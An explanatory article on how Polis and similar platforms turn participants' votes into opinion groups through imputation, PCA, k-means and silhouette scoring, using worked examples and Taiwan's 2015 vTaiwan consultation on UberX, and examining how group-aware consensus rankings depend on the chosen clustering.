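# How Polis and similar platforms find opinion groups by clustering votes

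## Polis and the idea of an opinion group

Polis is an open-source web application for collecting the opinions of large numbers of people on a single topic. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software uses the votes to sort participants into a few "opinion groups", then lists the statements that set each group apart and those on which the groups agree. Governments, political movements, journalists and researchers have used Polis, and several other platforms copy or adapt its method.

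*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) explains the procedure with a toy conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. A participant follows a link, sees a card with one statement, such as "Dogs are more loyal", and can agree, disagree or pass. A counter shows how many statements remain. After each vote the next card appears, and the participant can leave at any time. Participants can also enter a new statement of at most 140 characters, such as "Rabbits are undervalued", in a box below the card. The statement has to make sense on its own because participants cannot reply to one another.

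Conveners, the people or bodies that set up a conversation, describe the topic and write the first statements. They may include statements about the voters themselves ("I currently own a cat"), which later help them interpret the groups. They choose whether a new statement goes out at once or waits for approval, and they can remove statements. They also control who hears about the conversation, which Gelauff suggests may matter more than the settings.

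Onlookers usually see only the results, presented as a map and a report. The map places people who voted alike close together and outlines each opinion group. The report lists each group's typical statements and the points of agreement. Gelauff observes that both press coverage and research papers tend to lead with the number of groups.

Polis dates from 2012. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, class it as a wiki survey (*Polis*, 2021). The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy described this format, which is named after Wikipedia. A wiki survey is "greedy" because it accepts as many or as few answers as each person wants to give, "collaborative" because respondents write the items, and "adaptive" because earlier answers influence which item comes next. It is meant to fill a gap between polls and focus groups. Answers to a poll with fixed questions are easy to count,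 but the questions cover only what the pollster thought of. Focus groups let people raise their own points but are hard to scale. All Our Ideas, an earlier wiki survey, ranks items by asking respondents to choose between two at a time, whereas Polis asks about one statement at a time and uses the answers to find opinion groups.

### From votes to groups

The software keeps the votes in a table, the vote matrix, with one row per participant and one column per statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. A cell stays empty if the participant never voted on the statement. Six people in the pet conversation might produce this matrix (the votes are invented):

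| | Dogs are more loyal | Cats require less care | Rabbits are undervalued | Pets should see a vet every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | | +1 |
| Carla | +1 | | 0 | +1 |
| David | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Eva | −1 | +1 | | +1 |
| Farid | | | +1 | +1 |

Seven of the 24 cells, or 29%, are empty, and this share is called the sparsity of the matrix. A zero means that someone read the statement and passed, as Carla did on the one about rabbits. An empty cell means that no response was recorded. Ana, for example, may have left before anyone had written the rabbit statement. Sparsity is inherent in a wiki survey because new statements keep arriving and people stop when they like. The calculations that follow need a number in every cell, so the software fills the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation.

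Participants can be plotted on a sheet of paper by their votes on two statements, with one axis for each, but a hundred statements would need a hundred axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces these to two. It finds the direction along which the participants are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and these become the axes of the map. Each direction is a weighted mixture of statements. Divisive statements get large weights, and a statement that everyone supports gets almost none. In the pet example, the main direction would run from the dog people (Ana, Ben and Carla) to the cat people (David and Eva). The statement about vets would contribute nothing to it, since everybody who voted on it agreed. Farid would land near the middle, having voted on neither of the statements that divide the others.

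K-means then divides the map into K groups. It places K centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated ones, so it never reports a single group. K-means also divides points that form no distinct clusters. With K set to two, it splits an evenly spread crowd in half just as readily as it separates two distant crowds. Farid has to join either the dog people or the cat people, although he has voted on neither question. In *Opinion Groups*, the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, calls k-means very limited in the patterns it can find, but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret.

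### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

Polis became known mostly through its use in Taiwan. After the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which protesters occupied the parliament, the government worked with g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of volunteer programmers, on a public process for drafting regulations. They named it vTaiwan, and its best-known case concerned UberX, the Uber service in which drivers carry passengers in their own cars.

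Accounts of this case differ on the year and the number of participants. Gelauff places it in 2018, but the records are from 2015. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?*, an independent study of the daily voting data, reproduces time stamps which show that a moderator entered the first statements on 30 June 2015. Official voting ran from mid-July to mid-August, and a public meeting followed on 27 August. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives the number of participants as 3,000, while the developers report close to 2,000. Moats and Tseng's count of 1,737 people, 196 statements and 47,539 votes is preferable because they worked from the data.

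In *UberX 自用車載客* (roughly, "UberX carrying passengers in private cars"), vTaiwan asked people whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. It told them to begin with "I feel", give one feeling per statement and avoid questions. It added in a note that the system was meant to find varied groups and shared opinions, not to count heads. Moats and Tseng point out that this was a yes-or-no question, which may by itself have made two opposing groups more likely.

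Polis eventually found two groups, which Small and colleagues describe as people in favour of Uber and people opposed to it. When a data scientist at Polis recomputed the groups day by day, there were four on 15 July, three on 16 July, two by 17 July and two at the end. The first PCA direction matched the division over Uber and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. A map with these two axes therefore leaves out more than 70% of the variation.

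Moats and Tseng saw "one large spectrum with two poles" in the developers' own plot, where the colours indicated two groups. They also found that many members of the "anti-Uber" group voted for statements praising Uber's low prices or flexible work. Their own diagrams use only agree votes, and they concede that the disagree votes might show a sharper split. Even so, the evidence for two separate camps in the most famous Polis conversation is weaker than the usual account suggests. The statements became more plainly for or against Uber shortly after the software had settled on two groups. Moats and Tseng could not tell whether participants were reacting to the display or the display was picking up a division already under way.

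Both groups supported liability insurance, fair regulation and better taxis. Agreement depended on how statements were worded. According to Small and colleagues, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. The developers single out as outstanding a statement that the government should respond to Uber by improving the supervision of taxis, so that taxi drivers and passengers could enjoy the same quality of service. Uber, an interested party, published an analysis of the results in which 95% of the 233 people who voted on this statement agreed with it. These voters were about one in seven participants. Of the 555 people who voted on a statement about passenger insurance, 92% agreed.

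These bases are small because the vote matrix is sparse. The totals that Moats and Tseng give would leave about 86% of it empty. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because moderators removed many statements before most people could vote on them. The developers' analysis kept 98 statements and the 1,238 participants who had cast at least seven votes. Even if every recorded vote had fallen within that smaller matrix, about 60% of it would have been empty.

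### What followed

Shareable reports that at the August meeting Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to obtain professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows a more tentative outcome, and in it the chair describes the whole exercise up to that point as "stage zero opinion collection". Audrey Tang, the programmer who presented the Polis results and later became digital minister, showed six joint recommendations, and the presentation included the remark that some of them contradicted each other. The transport ministry's representative called UberX a high-grade version of the illegal unmetered taxi, while Uber's representatives cited the same Polis results as support for new rules. The company's lawyer promised to show its insurance policy to the office of Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had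 convened the process. He indicated that professional licences were a smaller obstacle than the requirement to buy new vehicles, and asked whether Taiwan needed another taxi company.

Uber was already under pressure from fines while the consultation was open, as reported in *Taiwan hits Uber with $1m in fines over nearly a year* (14 August 2015). Shareable reports that the government agreed in May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus, and that looser taxi rules were due from July. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and high-end services could operate through apps if they did not undercut existing fares. The agreement benefited taxi companies as well as their competitors, but it did not settle the dispute with Uber. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017), a court ruled in February 2016 that Uber's core business was passenger transport, the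 legislature steeply increased fines that December, and Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017. Six days later, Uber announced an arrangement with the ministry that would let it work through car rental companies.

The ministry later proposed changing the rental car rules as well. Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had excluded it from that consultation and had suggested that it become a taxi dispatch operator. Uber eventually joined the taxi system. Tang said in an interview that it did so because of social norms, "not because we forced them to", which is hard to reconcile with the fines, the court rulings and Uber's own protests. Polis probably helped to set the agenda, and the changes to the taxi rules fit what both groups had supported. But Uber's later history in Taiwan is poor evidence that the two groups accurately represented the public, since the ministry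 and the courts had their own reasons to act.

### Three meanings of "opinion group"

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* states that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. It says the term can mean the output of an algorithm, a set of people identified by their answers to a few hand-selected statements, or the hypothetical "real world" types of opinion behind the votes. Much of the confusion about Polis comes from switching between such meanings, so three of them need clear definitions.

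An opinion group, in the strict sense, is a cluster that the platform reports. Such groups always exist because k-means always returns clusters. They depend on the votes cast so far, the estimates used for missing votes, and the number of groups the software allows.

A camp is a group of people in the population who share an outlook and differ from others in a lasting way. If the pro-Uber cluster was a camp, we would expect mostly the same people to be grouped together even if the moderator had written different opening statements or a different method had drawn the boundaries. The participants in Taiwan came through invitations to interested parties and through social media, including paid advertisements aimed at a range of regions and at both men and women. These volunteers were diverse but were not a random sample, so a real division among them could be much larger or smaller in the country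 as a whole.

Finally, a cohesive group is a set of people who support one or more of the same statements and are numerous enough to deserve representation. Voting theorists have turned this idea into a formal requirement. Finding a cohesive group doesn't require a map. In the pet example, five of the six participants support the annual visit to the vet, and they come from both sides of the disagreement over cats and dogs. David and Farid both support the statement about rabbits, though k-means might well separate them. A person can belong to several cohesive groups, whereas k-means puts each participant in exactly one cluster.

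Which meaning matters depends on what a convener wants to claim. "The public is divided into two groups on Uber" is a claim about camps. A convener who only wants to choose statements that leave no sizeable set of like-minded people unheard may not need camps to exist, as long as the clusters can stand in for cohesive groups. The central questions about Polis and similar platforms are therefore when a reported opinion group is good evidence of a camp, and when it can adequately stand in for the people who support the same things.

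## How Polis computes the groups from the votes

Small and colleagues describe the steps from the vote matrix to the opinion groups in their 2021 paper. Two newer sources allow that description to be compared with program code. Gelauff worked through the Polis code alongside exported votes. Polis Community, a separate project, rewrote the calculation in Python as Red Dwarf, and the project's *API Reference* includes much of the source code. Gelauff reports that Red Dwarf now computes the groups for two related platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit.

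An invented conversation with 60 people and 20 statements, in four blocks of five, shows what each step does. The convener opens with blocks 1 and 4, and participants write blocks 2 and 3 later. Thirty people (A) and twenty people (B) vote on every statement. The other ten (C) leave before blocks 2 and 3 appear.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30 people) | agree | agree | disagree | agree |
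| B (20 people) | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |
| C (10 people) | disagree | not seen | not seen | agree |

B and C voted the same way on all ten statements that both saw. Only 100 of the 1,200 cells are empty, about 8%, a far smaller share than in the Uber conversation. Leaving early is also normal. Small and colleagues list as one of the method's limits that people who come early miss later statements unless they return.

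### Preparing the vote matrix

Polis codes votes as +1, 0 and −1, with a pass as 0, halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. The button reads "Pass / Unsure", so a zero may mean that the voter was unsure, was indifferent or found the statement badly worded. The later steps use squared differences, so an agree and a disagree are 4 apart, while an agree and a pass are 1 apart. One statement on which two people vote in opposite ways therefore counts as much as four on which one agrees and the other passes.

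Gelauff found that the database stores agree as −1 and disagree as +1, and that the export reverses these signs. Reversing every sign flips the map without changing any distances, so the groups stay the same. But a researcher who confuses the two conventions will report that each group supported the statements it rejected.

Polis assumes that people support the statements they write, so it records an agree vote for the author without asking. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their views of their own statements. For the 6,980 statements where this was possible, he predicted disagreement with 1,289, or 18.5%. This estimate is rough because there are no real votes to compare it with. The problem is clearer with conveners. In Gelauff's data, the median convener opened with 23 statements, and Polis would show that person agreeing with all 23, including any that contradict each other.

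The software then sets every entry to zero in the columns for statements that should not affect the groups, so that all voters have the same value there and the columns cannot separate them. These are statements that the convener has rejected, statements about the voters themselves, and, where new statements need approval, those still waiting for it.

Next comes the imputation of the empty cells. Polis fills each one with the average of the votes that other people cast on the same statement:

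mean of statement j = (agree votes − disagree votes) / (all votes on j, including passes)

Small and colleagues justify this only as a common way to handle missing data. In the example, 30 people agree with each statement in block 2 and 20 disagree, so the ten members of C each receive (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. In block 3 they receive −0.2. The software therefore places them slightly on A's side on ten statements, only because A is larger than B.

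PCA begins by subtracting each statement's mean from its column. The example then looks like this, with each value standing for five statements:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An imputed cell always becomes zero at this point, so it adds nothing to a person's position. A pass, however, can affect the position. On a popular statement with a mean of 0.8, someone who passes ends up 0.8 below the average, while someone who never saw the statement is placed at the average.

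### The seven-vote minimum

When people cast few votes, their rows are mostly averages, so they would clump in the middle of the map. Polis therefore leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. Small and colleagues call the number "somewhat arbitrary" and say they tuned it through experience. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* describes it as a "magic number" that is often seven and sometimes stricter. According to Gelauff, the software also includes people who had at some point voted on every available statement, and makes an exception for very small conversations.

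The rule excludes many people. In Gelauff's collection of conversations, a quarter of the participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% came back for another. The reported groups therefore consist of people who had the time or interest to keep voting.

The paper and the Python version seem to apply the rule at different points. Small and colleagues write that they remove these participants from the conversation, and they mention this before they discuss PCA. In Red Dwarf, the filter labelled as the one Polis uses before PCA only blanks out statements, and a separate function picks the people with enough votes for clustering. If Polis works in the same order, a person with three votes can influence the averages and the map's axes without belonging to a group. All sixty people in the example pass the test because even the members of C cast ten votes.

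### Placing participants on the map

PCA spreads the participants out by giving each statement a weight. A participant's position on an axis is found by multiplying each of their centred votes by its statement's weight and adding up the results. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise making every weight larger would increase the spread without limit.

Polis finds the weights by power iteration. It starts with some set of weights and computes everyone's position. To get each statement's new weight, it multiplies every participant's centred vote on that statement by the participant's position and adds up the results. It then shrinks the weights so that their squares sum to 1, and repeats. Statements that separate the people at the two ends gain weight with every round. In the example, if the weights start out equal on block 1 and zero elsewhere, they come within 0.001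 of their final values after three rounds. Each round divides the remaining error by the ratio of the variation captured by the first axis to that captured by the second, which is 19 in the example and would be about 3.5 in the Uber conversation.

The first axis gives each statement a weight of 0.273 in block 1, 0.251 in block 2 and −0.251 in block 3. Statements in block 4 get zero because everyone agrees on them. A's position on this axis is therefore 5 × 0.273 × 1 + 10 × 0.251 × 0.8, or about 3.4. The second axis's weights for blocks 1 to 4 are −0.354, 0.193, −0.193 and 0. The first axis captures 95% of the variation and the second captures the remaining 5%, because three points always fit on a plane.

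Reducing the votes to two axes discards a good deal of information in real conversations, and k-means cannot recover it because it receives only the two coordinates. A division that appears only on a third axis cannot produce an opinion group, however sharp it is. Small and colleagues say they keep two axes because a two-dimensional map is useful for display and further analysis.

### Rescaling for missing votes

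A participant who has answered little still lands too close to the centre, even with the seven-vote minimum. Polis corrects for this by multiplying both coordinates by

√(C / C_p)

where C is the number of statements and C_p the number on which participant p has voted. Somebody who has voted on everything stays where they are, and everyone else moves outwards.

A person who shares B's opinions but has voted on a random half of the statements would land, on average, halfway between the centre and B. Multiplying their distance from the centre by C/C_p, which is 2 here, would move them to B's position. Small and colleagues tested this stronger correction and found it too aggressive early on, probably because it assumes that a participant's later votes will resemble the first few. Using the square root instead moves the person to about 71% of B's distance from the centre. The factor is still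 3.7 for a participant who has voted on seven of 98 statements, so changing one vote moves them 3.7 times as far as it would move someone who had voted on everything.

The correction also depends on the votes cast so far being typical of the missing ones. Often they aren't, because routing, the rule that decides which statement a participant sees next, favours statements with large PCA weights. The first votes therefore place people further from the centre than votes on randomly chosen statements would, and the rescaling then moves them too far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their treatment of missing data "somewhat ad hoc". Gelauff reports that Polis chose statements with equal probability until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug, so the problem did not arise in those periods.

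Another bug affected the rescaling. Small and colleagues found that the software counted rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them, probably because the zeros used to blank out their columns are also the code for a pass. Suppose the convener has rejected 98 of a conversation's 196 statements, and a participant has voted on 20 of the rest. The factor should be √(98/20), or 2.2. If the 98 rejected statements are counted both in the total and as votes, the factor is √(196/118), or 1.3. The developers promised to fix this in a future release. Red Dwarf also fills rejected columns with zeros, but its code comments include a suggestion to try empty cells instead.

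In the example, A and B have voted on everything, so their positions do not change. C has voted on half, so its factor is √2, or about 1.41.

| | Position before rescaling | Factor | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.37, −0.23) | 1 | (3.37, −0.23) |
| B | (−4.37, −0.54) | 1 | (−4.37, −0.54) |
| C | (−1.36, 1.77) | 1.41 | (−1.93, 2.51) |

The rescaling increases the distance between B and C from 3.8 to 3.9, and the full factor of 2 would have increased it to 4.4. Rescaling changes how far people are from the centre but not their direction, and C's ten votes point in a different direction from B's twenty. The method works on average when votes are missing at random, but the members of C are all missing the same two blocks.

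### Dividing the map into groups

K-means tries to make the following total as small as possible:

the sum, over all participants, of (distance to the centre of their own cluster)²

Polis runs the clustering twice. The first run uses Lloyd's algorithm, which alternates between assigning people to centres and moving the centres, as in the pet example. It produces 100 small clusters, which reduce the data the server has to send to participants' browsers whenever the map changes. The second run groups these small clusters into the opinion groups. In a conversation with 2,000 participants, the second run would handle 100 points, each standing for an average of 20 people. Small and colleagues do not specify whether a small cluster of fifty people counts for more than one with a single member. If it does not, people on the sparse edges of the map have more influence on the groups than people in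 the crowded parts.

Red Dwarf's standard clustering function skips this stage and clusters the participants directly. In version 0.3.0 (April 2025), Polis Community added a separate component that can imitate the small clusters, according to its *Changelog*. Red Dwarf also has a fixed rule, intended to match Polis, that takes the first distinct positions in the data as the starting centres. But the function it uses to remove duplicates also sorts the positions, so the starting centres are the ones nearest one end of the first axis.

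With K set to 2, the example would start with centres on B and C. A is 6.0 from C and 7.7 from B, so it joins C. The centre of that cluster then moves three quarters of the way towards A, because A has thirty members and C has ten. C is now 4.5 from its own centre and 3.9 from B, so it joins B. This leaves A alone, and no position changes cluster again. Starting from any other pair of positions gives the same result.

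### Choosing the number of groups

K-means needs to know K in advance. A comparison of the squared distances cannot settle it, because the best possible total never gets worse when one more centre is available. Polis uses the silhouette coefficient instead. For each point i it compares two averages:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from i to the other members of its own cluster, and b(i) is the average distance from i to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster, a score near 0 means it could belong to either, and a negative score means it would fit better in the other cluster. Polis computes the average score for each K and keeps the K with the highest average. The search must start at K = 2 because b(i) is undefined when there is only one cluster.

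Treating the sixty people as separate points, the division into A on one side and B with C on the other gives:

| | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (30 people) | 0 | 7.15 | 1.00 |
| B (20 people) | 1.35 | 7.75 | 0.83 |
| C (10 people) | 2.69 | 5.96 | 0.55 |

For a member of B, a is the average over 19 people at distance zero and ten people at distance 3.91, which is 39.1/29. The mean score is (30 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.83 + 10 × 0.55)/60, or about 0.87. With three groups, all members of a group share the same position, so every a is zero and the mean score is 1.0, the highest possible. There are only three distinct positions, so the rule gives three groups.

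According to the Computational Democracy Project's *PCA*, participants are closer together on the map if they tend to agree and further apart if they tend to disagree. B and the third group, C, agree on every statement they have both voted on, but they are still half as far apart on the map as A and B, who disagree on 15 statements out of 20. The whole distance between B and C comes from statements that the members of C never saw.

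If they had stayed and voted like B, the map would have two positions and two groups. If they had instead sided with A on blocks 2 and 3, they would have been a real third group, with a combination of views found in neither of the others. Polis has only the votes they cast before leaving, so its report is the same in both cases. The Computational Democracy Project's *K-means* describes the silhouette coefficient as measuring how well the clustering explains the data. But Polis computes the coefficient on data that include imputed votes, which the calculation treats the same as real ones.

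Unlike the people in the example, real participants rarely vote identically. With identical votes, even one missing statement would be enough to create a third group. Variation within the groups makes the test more demanding. If the members of each group scatter but the distances between groups stay the same, three groups still score better than two until the average distance between two members of the same group reaches about 1.3, a third of the distance between B and C. Switching one vote from agree to disagree in the first three blocks moves a person with complete votes by 0.6 to 0.9, so the spurious group remains when opinions within each group vary somewhat but disappears when people within each group differ on many statements.

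The two-stage procedure also affects the result here. With identical votes, the first run can produce only three small clusters, one for each position. If Polis computes the silhouette over these clusters rather than over people, three groups score 0, because a point alone in its cluster conventionally scores 0. Two groups score 0.28, so Polis would report two. This depends on the votes being identical, so it offers little protection in practice. Once sixty people have sixty slightly different positions, each can have their own small cluster, and the silhouette is in effect computed over individual people again.

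The code has another limit that the 2021 paper leaves out. Gelauff found that the largest K it tries is

min(5, 2 + floor(count / 12))

where "floor" means rounding down. With a count below 12, only two groups are possible. Three become possible at 12, four at 24 and five at 36. Gelauff does not define the count. If it refers to people, the example could have up to five groups. If it refers to small clusters, the version with identical votes could have only two, whatever the silhouette. The cap makes sense as a precaution, since five groups among fifteen people would mean little, and the developers themselves say that the method needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements. It made no difference in the conversations that Gelauff analysed, all of which were large enough for five groups. He adds that the code applies the same limit when it splits groups into subgroups, a level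 that the paper does not mention.

### Updating the groups while people vote

Polis repeats the whole calculation as votes come in, and early in a conversation a few votes can change which K scores best. To keep groups from appearing and vanishing on the map participants see, Polis changes the number of groups only after a new K has scored best four times in a row. If the map shows two groups and the best values in successive rounds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the third group appears only after the eighth round. The rule ignores how many votes arrived between calculations and how much the scores differed. If late votes change the best K and too few calculations follow, the final report can show a number of groups that no longer has the best silhouette score.

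Each round also starts from the previous round's result, which is called a warm start. For PCA, the software reuses the old weights. A few new votes barely change the best direction, so power iteration needs only a few iterations to find it again, and a server can keep up with a live conversation. Given enough iterations, it would reach the same axis from almost any starting point.

That is not true of k-means. Gelauff reports that Polis carries over the old centres here too. K-means stops at the first grouping that another round cannot improve, which may not be the best one. For example, if four people are at the corners of a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high, two centres that start side by side separate left from right, with a total squared distance of 4. Centres that start one above the other separate top from bottom, with a total of 9, and stay there because each person is 1.5 from their own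 centre and 2.5 from the other. A warm start can preserve the worse grouping long after a fresh start would have found the better one.

The groups in a finished report therefore depend on the order in which votes arrived and on when the software ran, but the exported files record only the last state. This is one reason Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported votes. Red Dwarf partly solves the problem because it can start from centres saved by Polis. This helps to check whether the two programs agree, but it also carries over the effects of earlier rounds.

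## How the groups decide which statements are reported

After Polis forms the opinion groups, it counts each group's votes on every statement. These counts determine which statements the report lists as typical of a group and which it ranks as common ground. Conveners who ignore the map and read only the lists are therefore still relying on the groups.

In a hypothetical conversation, 1,000 people each vote agree or disagree on two statements, X and Y, and Polis reports one group of 700 and another of 300.

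| | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% agree | 30% agree | 72% agree |
| Y | 60% agree | 60% agree | 60% agree |

### Estimating support within a group

Small and colleagues estimate the probability that a member of group g casts vote v (agree, disagree or pass) on statement c as

P_v(g, c) = (1 + N_v(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

where N_v(g, c) is the number of members who cast that vote and N(g, c) is the number who voted on the statement at all, including those who passed. Members who never saw the statement do not count. For agreement with X in the larger group, the estimate is 631/702, or 0.899, which is almost exactly the plain percentage.

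The added 1 and 2 matter when there are few votes. If two members have voted and both agreed, the plain percentage is 100%, but the estimate is 3/4. If nobody has voted, the estimate is 1/2. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the extra terms smooth out estimates based on few votes and keep the software from dividing by zero. But the adjustment is small. Three agree votes out of three give 0.80, while 790 out of 1,000 give 0.79, so a statement that hardly anyone has seen can still rank above one that hundreds have voted on.

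### What sets a group apart

A statement that 95% of every group supports reveals little about any one of them. To find the statements that distinguish a group, Polis compares its members with everybody else:

R_v(g, c) = P_v(g, c) / P_v(everyone outside g, c)

The developers call this ratio representativeness. For agreement with X in the larger group, it is 0.899/0.301, so members are about three times as likely to agree as other participants. For Y, the ratio is 1 in both groups, so Y is representative of neither.

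Small and colleagues call R an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of probabilities, so its value depends on whether it compares agreement or disagreement. The smaller group is about seven times as likely as the larger one to disagree with X (70% versus 10%), although the gap is the same 60 percentage points as for agreement. A true odds ratio would be 21 for both agreement and disagreement.

A ratio of three could also arise by chance if only a few people had voted, so Polis adds a significance test, which the developers describe as in essence Fisher's exact test. It measures how likely a difference this large would be if both sets of people were equally inclined to agree. Polis reports the result as a Z-statistic, roughly the number of standard errors between the two rates. An ordinary test for two proportions gives about 19 for X, but it would give 2.7 if only ten people in each group had voted,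 with nine agreeing in one and three in the other.

Polis multiplies this statistic by R to get what the Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* calls a "mashup number" of effect size and confidence. For each group, the software first looks for statements that are representative for agreement, and it considers disagreement only if it finds none. Even if the smaller group is most distinctive in rejecting X, the report will describe it by what it supports if any such statement qualifies.

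A high score on this test is poor evidence that the groups are distinct camps. K-means formed the groups from the same votes the test compares, so even two halves of an evenly spread crowd will differ significantly on many statements.

The report also arranges statements on a line from "consensus" to "divisive", which users can easily misread. In *Unexpected behavior in beeswarm (consensus vs divisive) visualization*, a GitHub discussion, a convener describes a conversation with 193 voters. Most people in every group seemed to reject the statement at the divisive end, and Polis also listed it among the majority opinions. The discussion traces the statement's placement to "extremity", which Small and colleagues define as the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary participant whose only vote is to agree with the statement. That would explain the placement, because the distance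 is proportional to 1 minus the statement's mean vote. The distance for a statement with a mean of −0.8 is therefore nine times the distance for the same statement worded the opposite way, with a mean of +0.8.

### Group-aware consensus

To rank statements as common ground, Polis multiplies the estimated probabilities of agreeing over all the opinion groups:

C(c) = P_agree(g₁, c) × P_agree(g₂, c) × … × P_agree(g_K, c)

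This is group-aware consensus. X scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and Y scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so Y ranks first, although X has more supporters overall. (These figures use plain percentages. The added 1 and 2 change them by less than 0.001.)

The developers intend the score to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which the largest group gets its way on every statement. A group's size hardly affects its influence on the score. If all ten members of a group vote against a statement, their estimated probability of agreeing is 1/12, so the statement cannot score above 0.083 even if thousands of others support it. A single vote also counts for more in a small group. If one person in the group of 300 switches from disagreeing with X to agreeing, X's score rises by 1/90 of its value. The same switch in the group of 700 raises it by only 1/630.

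According to the Computational Democracy Project, a statement with 70–80% support in every group is more likely to score high than one that a few large groups push through. However, a statement that lacks a majority in one group can still outrank one that has a majority in every group. For example, a statement with 98% support in one group and 45% in another scores 0.44, while one with 65% in both scores 0.42.

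### Reporting one more group

Suppose Polis reports the larger group as two groups of 350 that differ only on statements other than X and Y. In each group, 90% agree with X and 60% with Y.

| | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 |
| Y | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 |

X now ranks above Y, although nobody has changed a vote. Support for X is 1.5 times as high as support for Y in the larger group and half as high in the smaller one, so with two groups X's score is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times Y's. Splitting the larger group multiplies this ratio by 1.5 again, raising it to 1.125. Splitting the smaller group would have lowered it to 0.375 and extended Y's lead.

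A large and varied majority may get three or four factors in the product while a minority gets one. The minority then loses influence because the majority is divided over something else, which undermines the purpose of the score.

The order of the statements still reverses between groupings when scores are geometric means (the square root of the product for two groups, the cube root for three). Y's mean is 0.6 in both groupings, while X's rises from 0.52 to 0.62. The reversal remains because taking a root never changes the order of statements within a grouping. The geometric mean does make scores easier to compare between conversations with different numbers of groups, because they no longer shrink as K grows.

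Weighting each group by its share of the participants would prevent the reversal, because the two halves of a split group would together count as much as the whole group. X would then score 0.9^0.7 × 0.3^0.3, or 0.65, against 0.60 for Y under either grouping. But X would win even before the split, and the smaller group would lose much of its protection.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, includes another option called max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. X gets 0.3 and Y gets 0.6 whether there are two groups or three, provided that the new groups have the same percentages as the one they were split from. Suppose instead that the larger group's 60% support for Y is the average of 70% among 560 people and 20% among the other 140. If Polis reports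 these as separate groups, Y falls to 0.2, while X stays at 0.3 as long as its support is at least 30% in both new groups.

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its score can "vary significantly" with the chosen groups, and says this shows how important the clustering method is. A convener can use the exported votes to recompute the ranking with other values of K. This seems worth doing when a decision depends on the exact order, as it did when Anthropic used the score to help select principles for a language model's constitution.

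### The case for agreement across groups

Unequal turnout is a good reason to look at groups separately. Polis participants are usually volunteers, and one side may recruit better. Suppose the smaller group recruits another 700 like-minded people and grows to 1,000. Total agreement with X falls from 72% to 55%, below total agreement with Y. The group-aware scores stay at 0.27 and 0.36, provided that Polis still finds the same two groups. A campaign that only adds like-minded voters can therefore easily win a count of total votes, but it gains little under the group-aware score.

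Supporters of the approach also have a political aim. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* classes such scores as bridging-based ranking, a term for algorithms meant to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". If two sides have to live with the same rules, a proposal that both can accept may last longer than one that has more total support but that one side resents. *Groups and consensus*, the documentation of a platform similar to Polis, explains that every group has equal weight, so the platform's consensus statements are not the result of a majority vote.

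Bridging can also work without separate groups. Gelauff notes that the researchers Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn treat Polis as the discrete case of a bridging system. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, uses a continuous version. It estimates where each voter and each note stands on a scale of disagreement, and how much support the note gets once these positions are taken into account. The positions explain the support for a note that only one side likes, but a note with broad appeal has more support than they explain. This calculation doesn't require choosing K, but it does require choosing a model and the number of scales.

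### Whether the winning statements are bland

Critics suspect that any search for agreement across groups will favour statements too vague to be worth opposing. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus with the help of AI personas, therefore uses a scoring rubric that rates quality separately from popularity. Its example is "the wage should be fair", which may get high support but a low quality score. The rubric relies on this pattern but does not test it.

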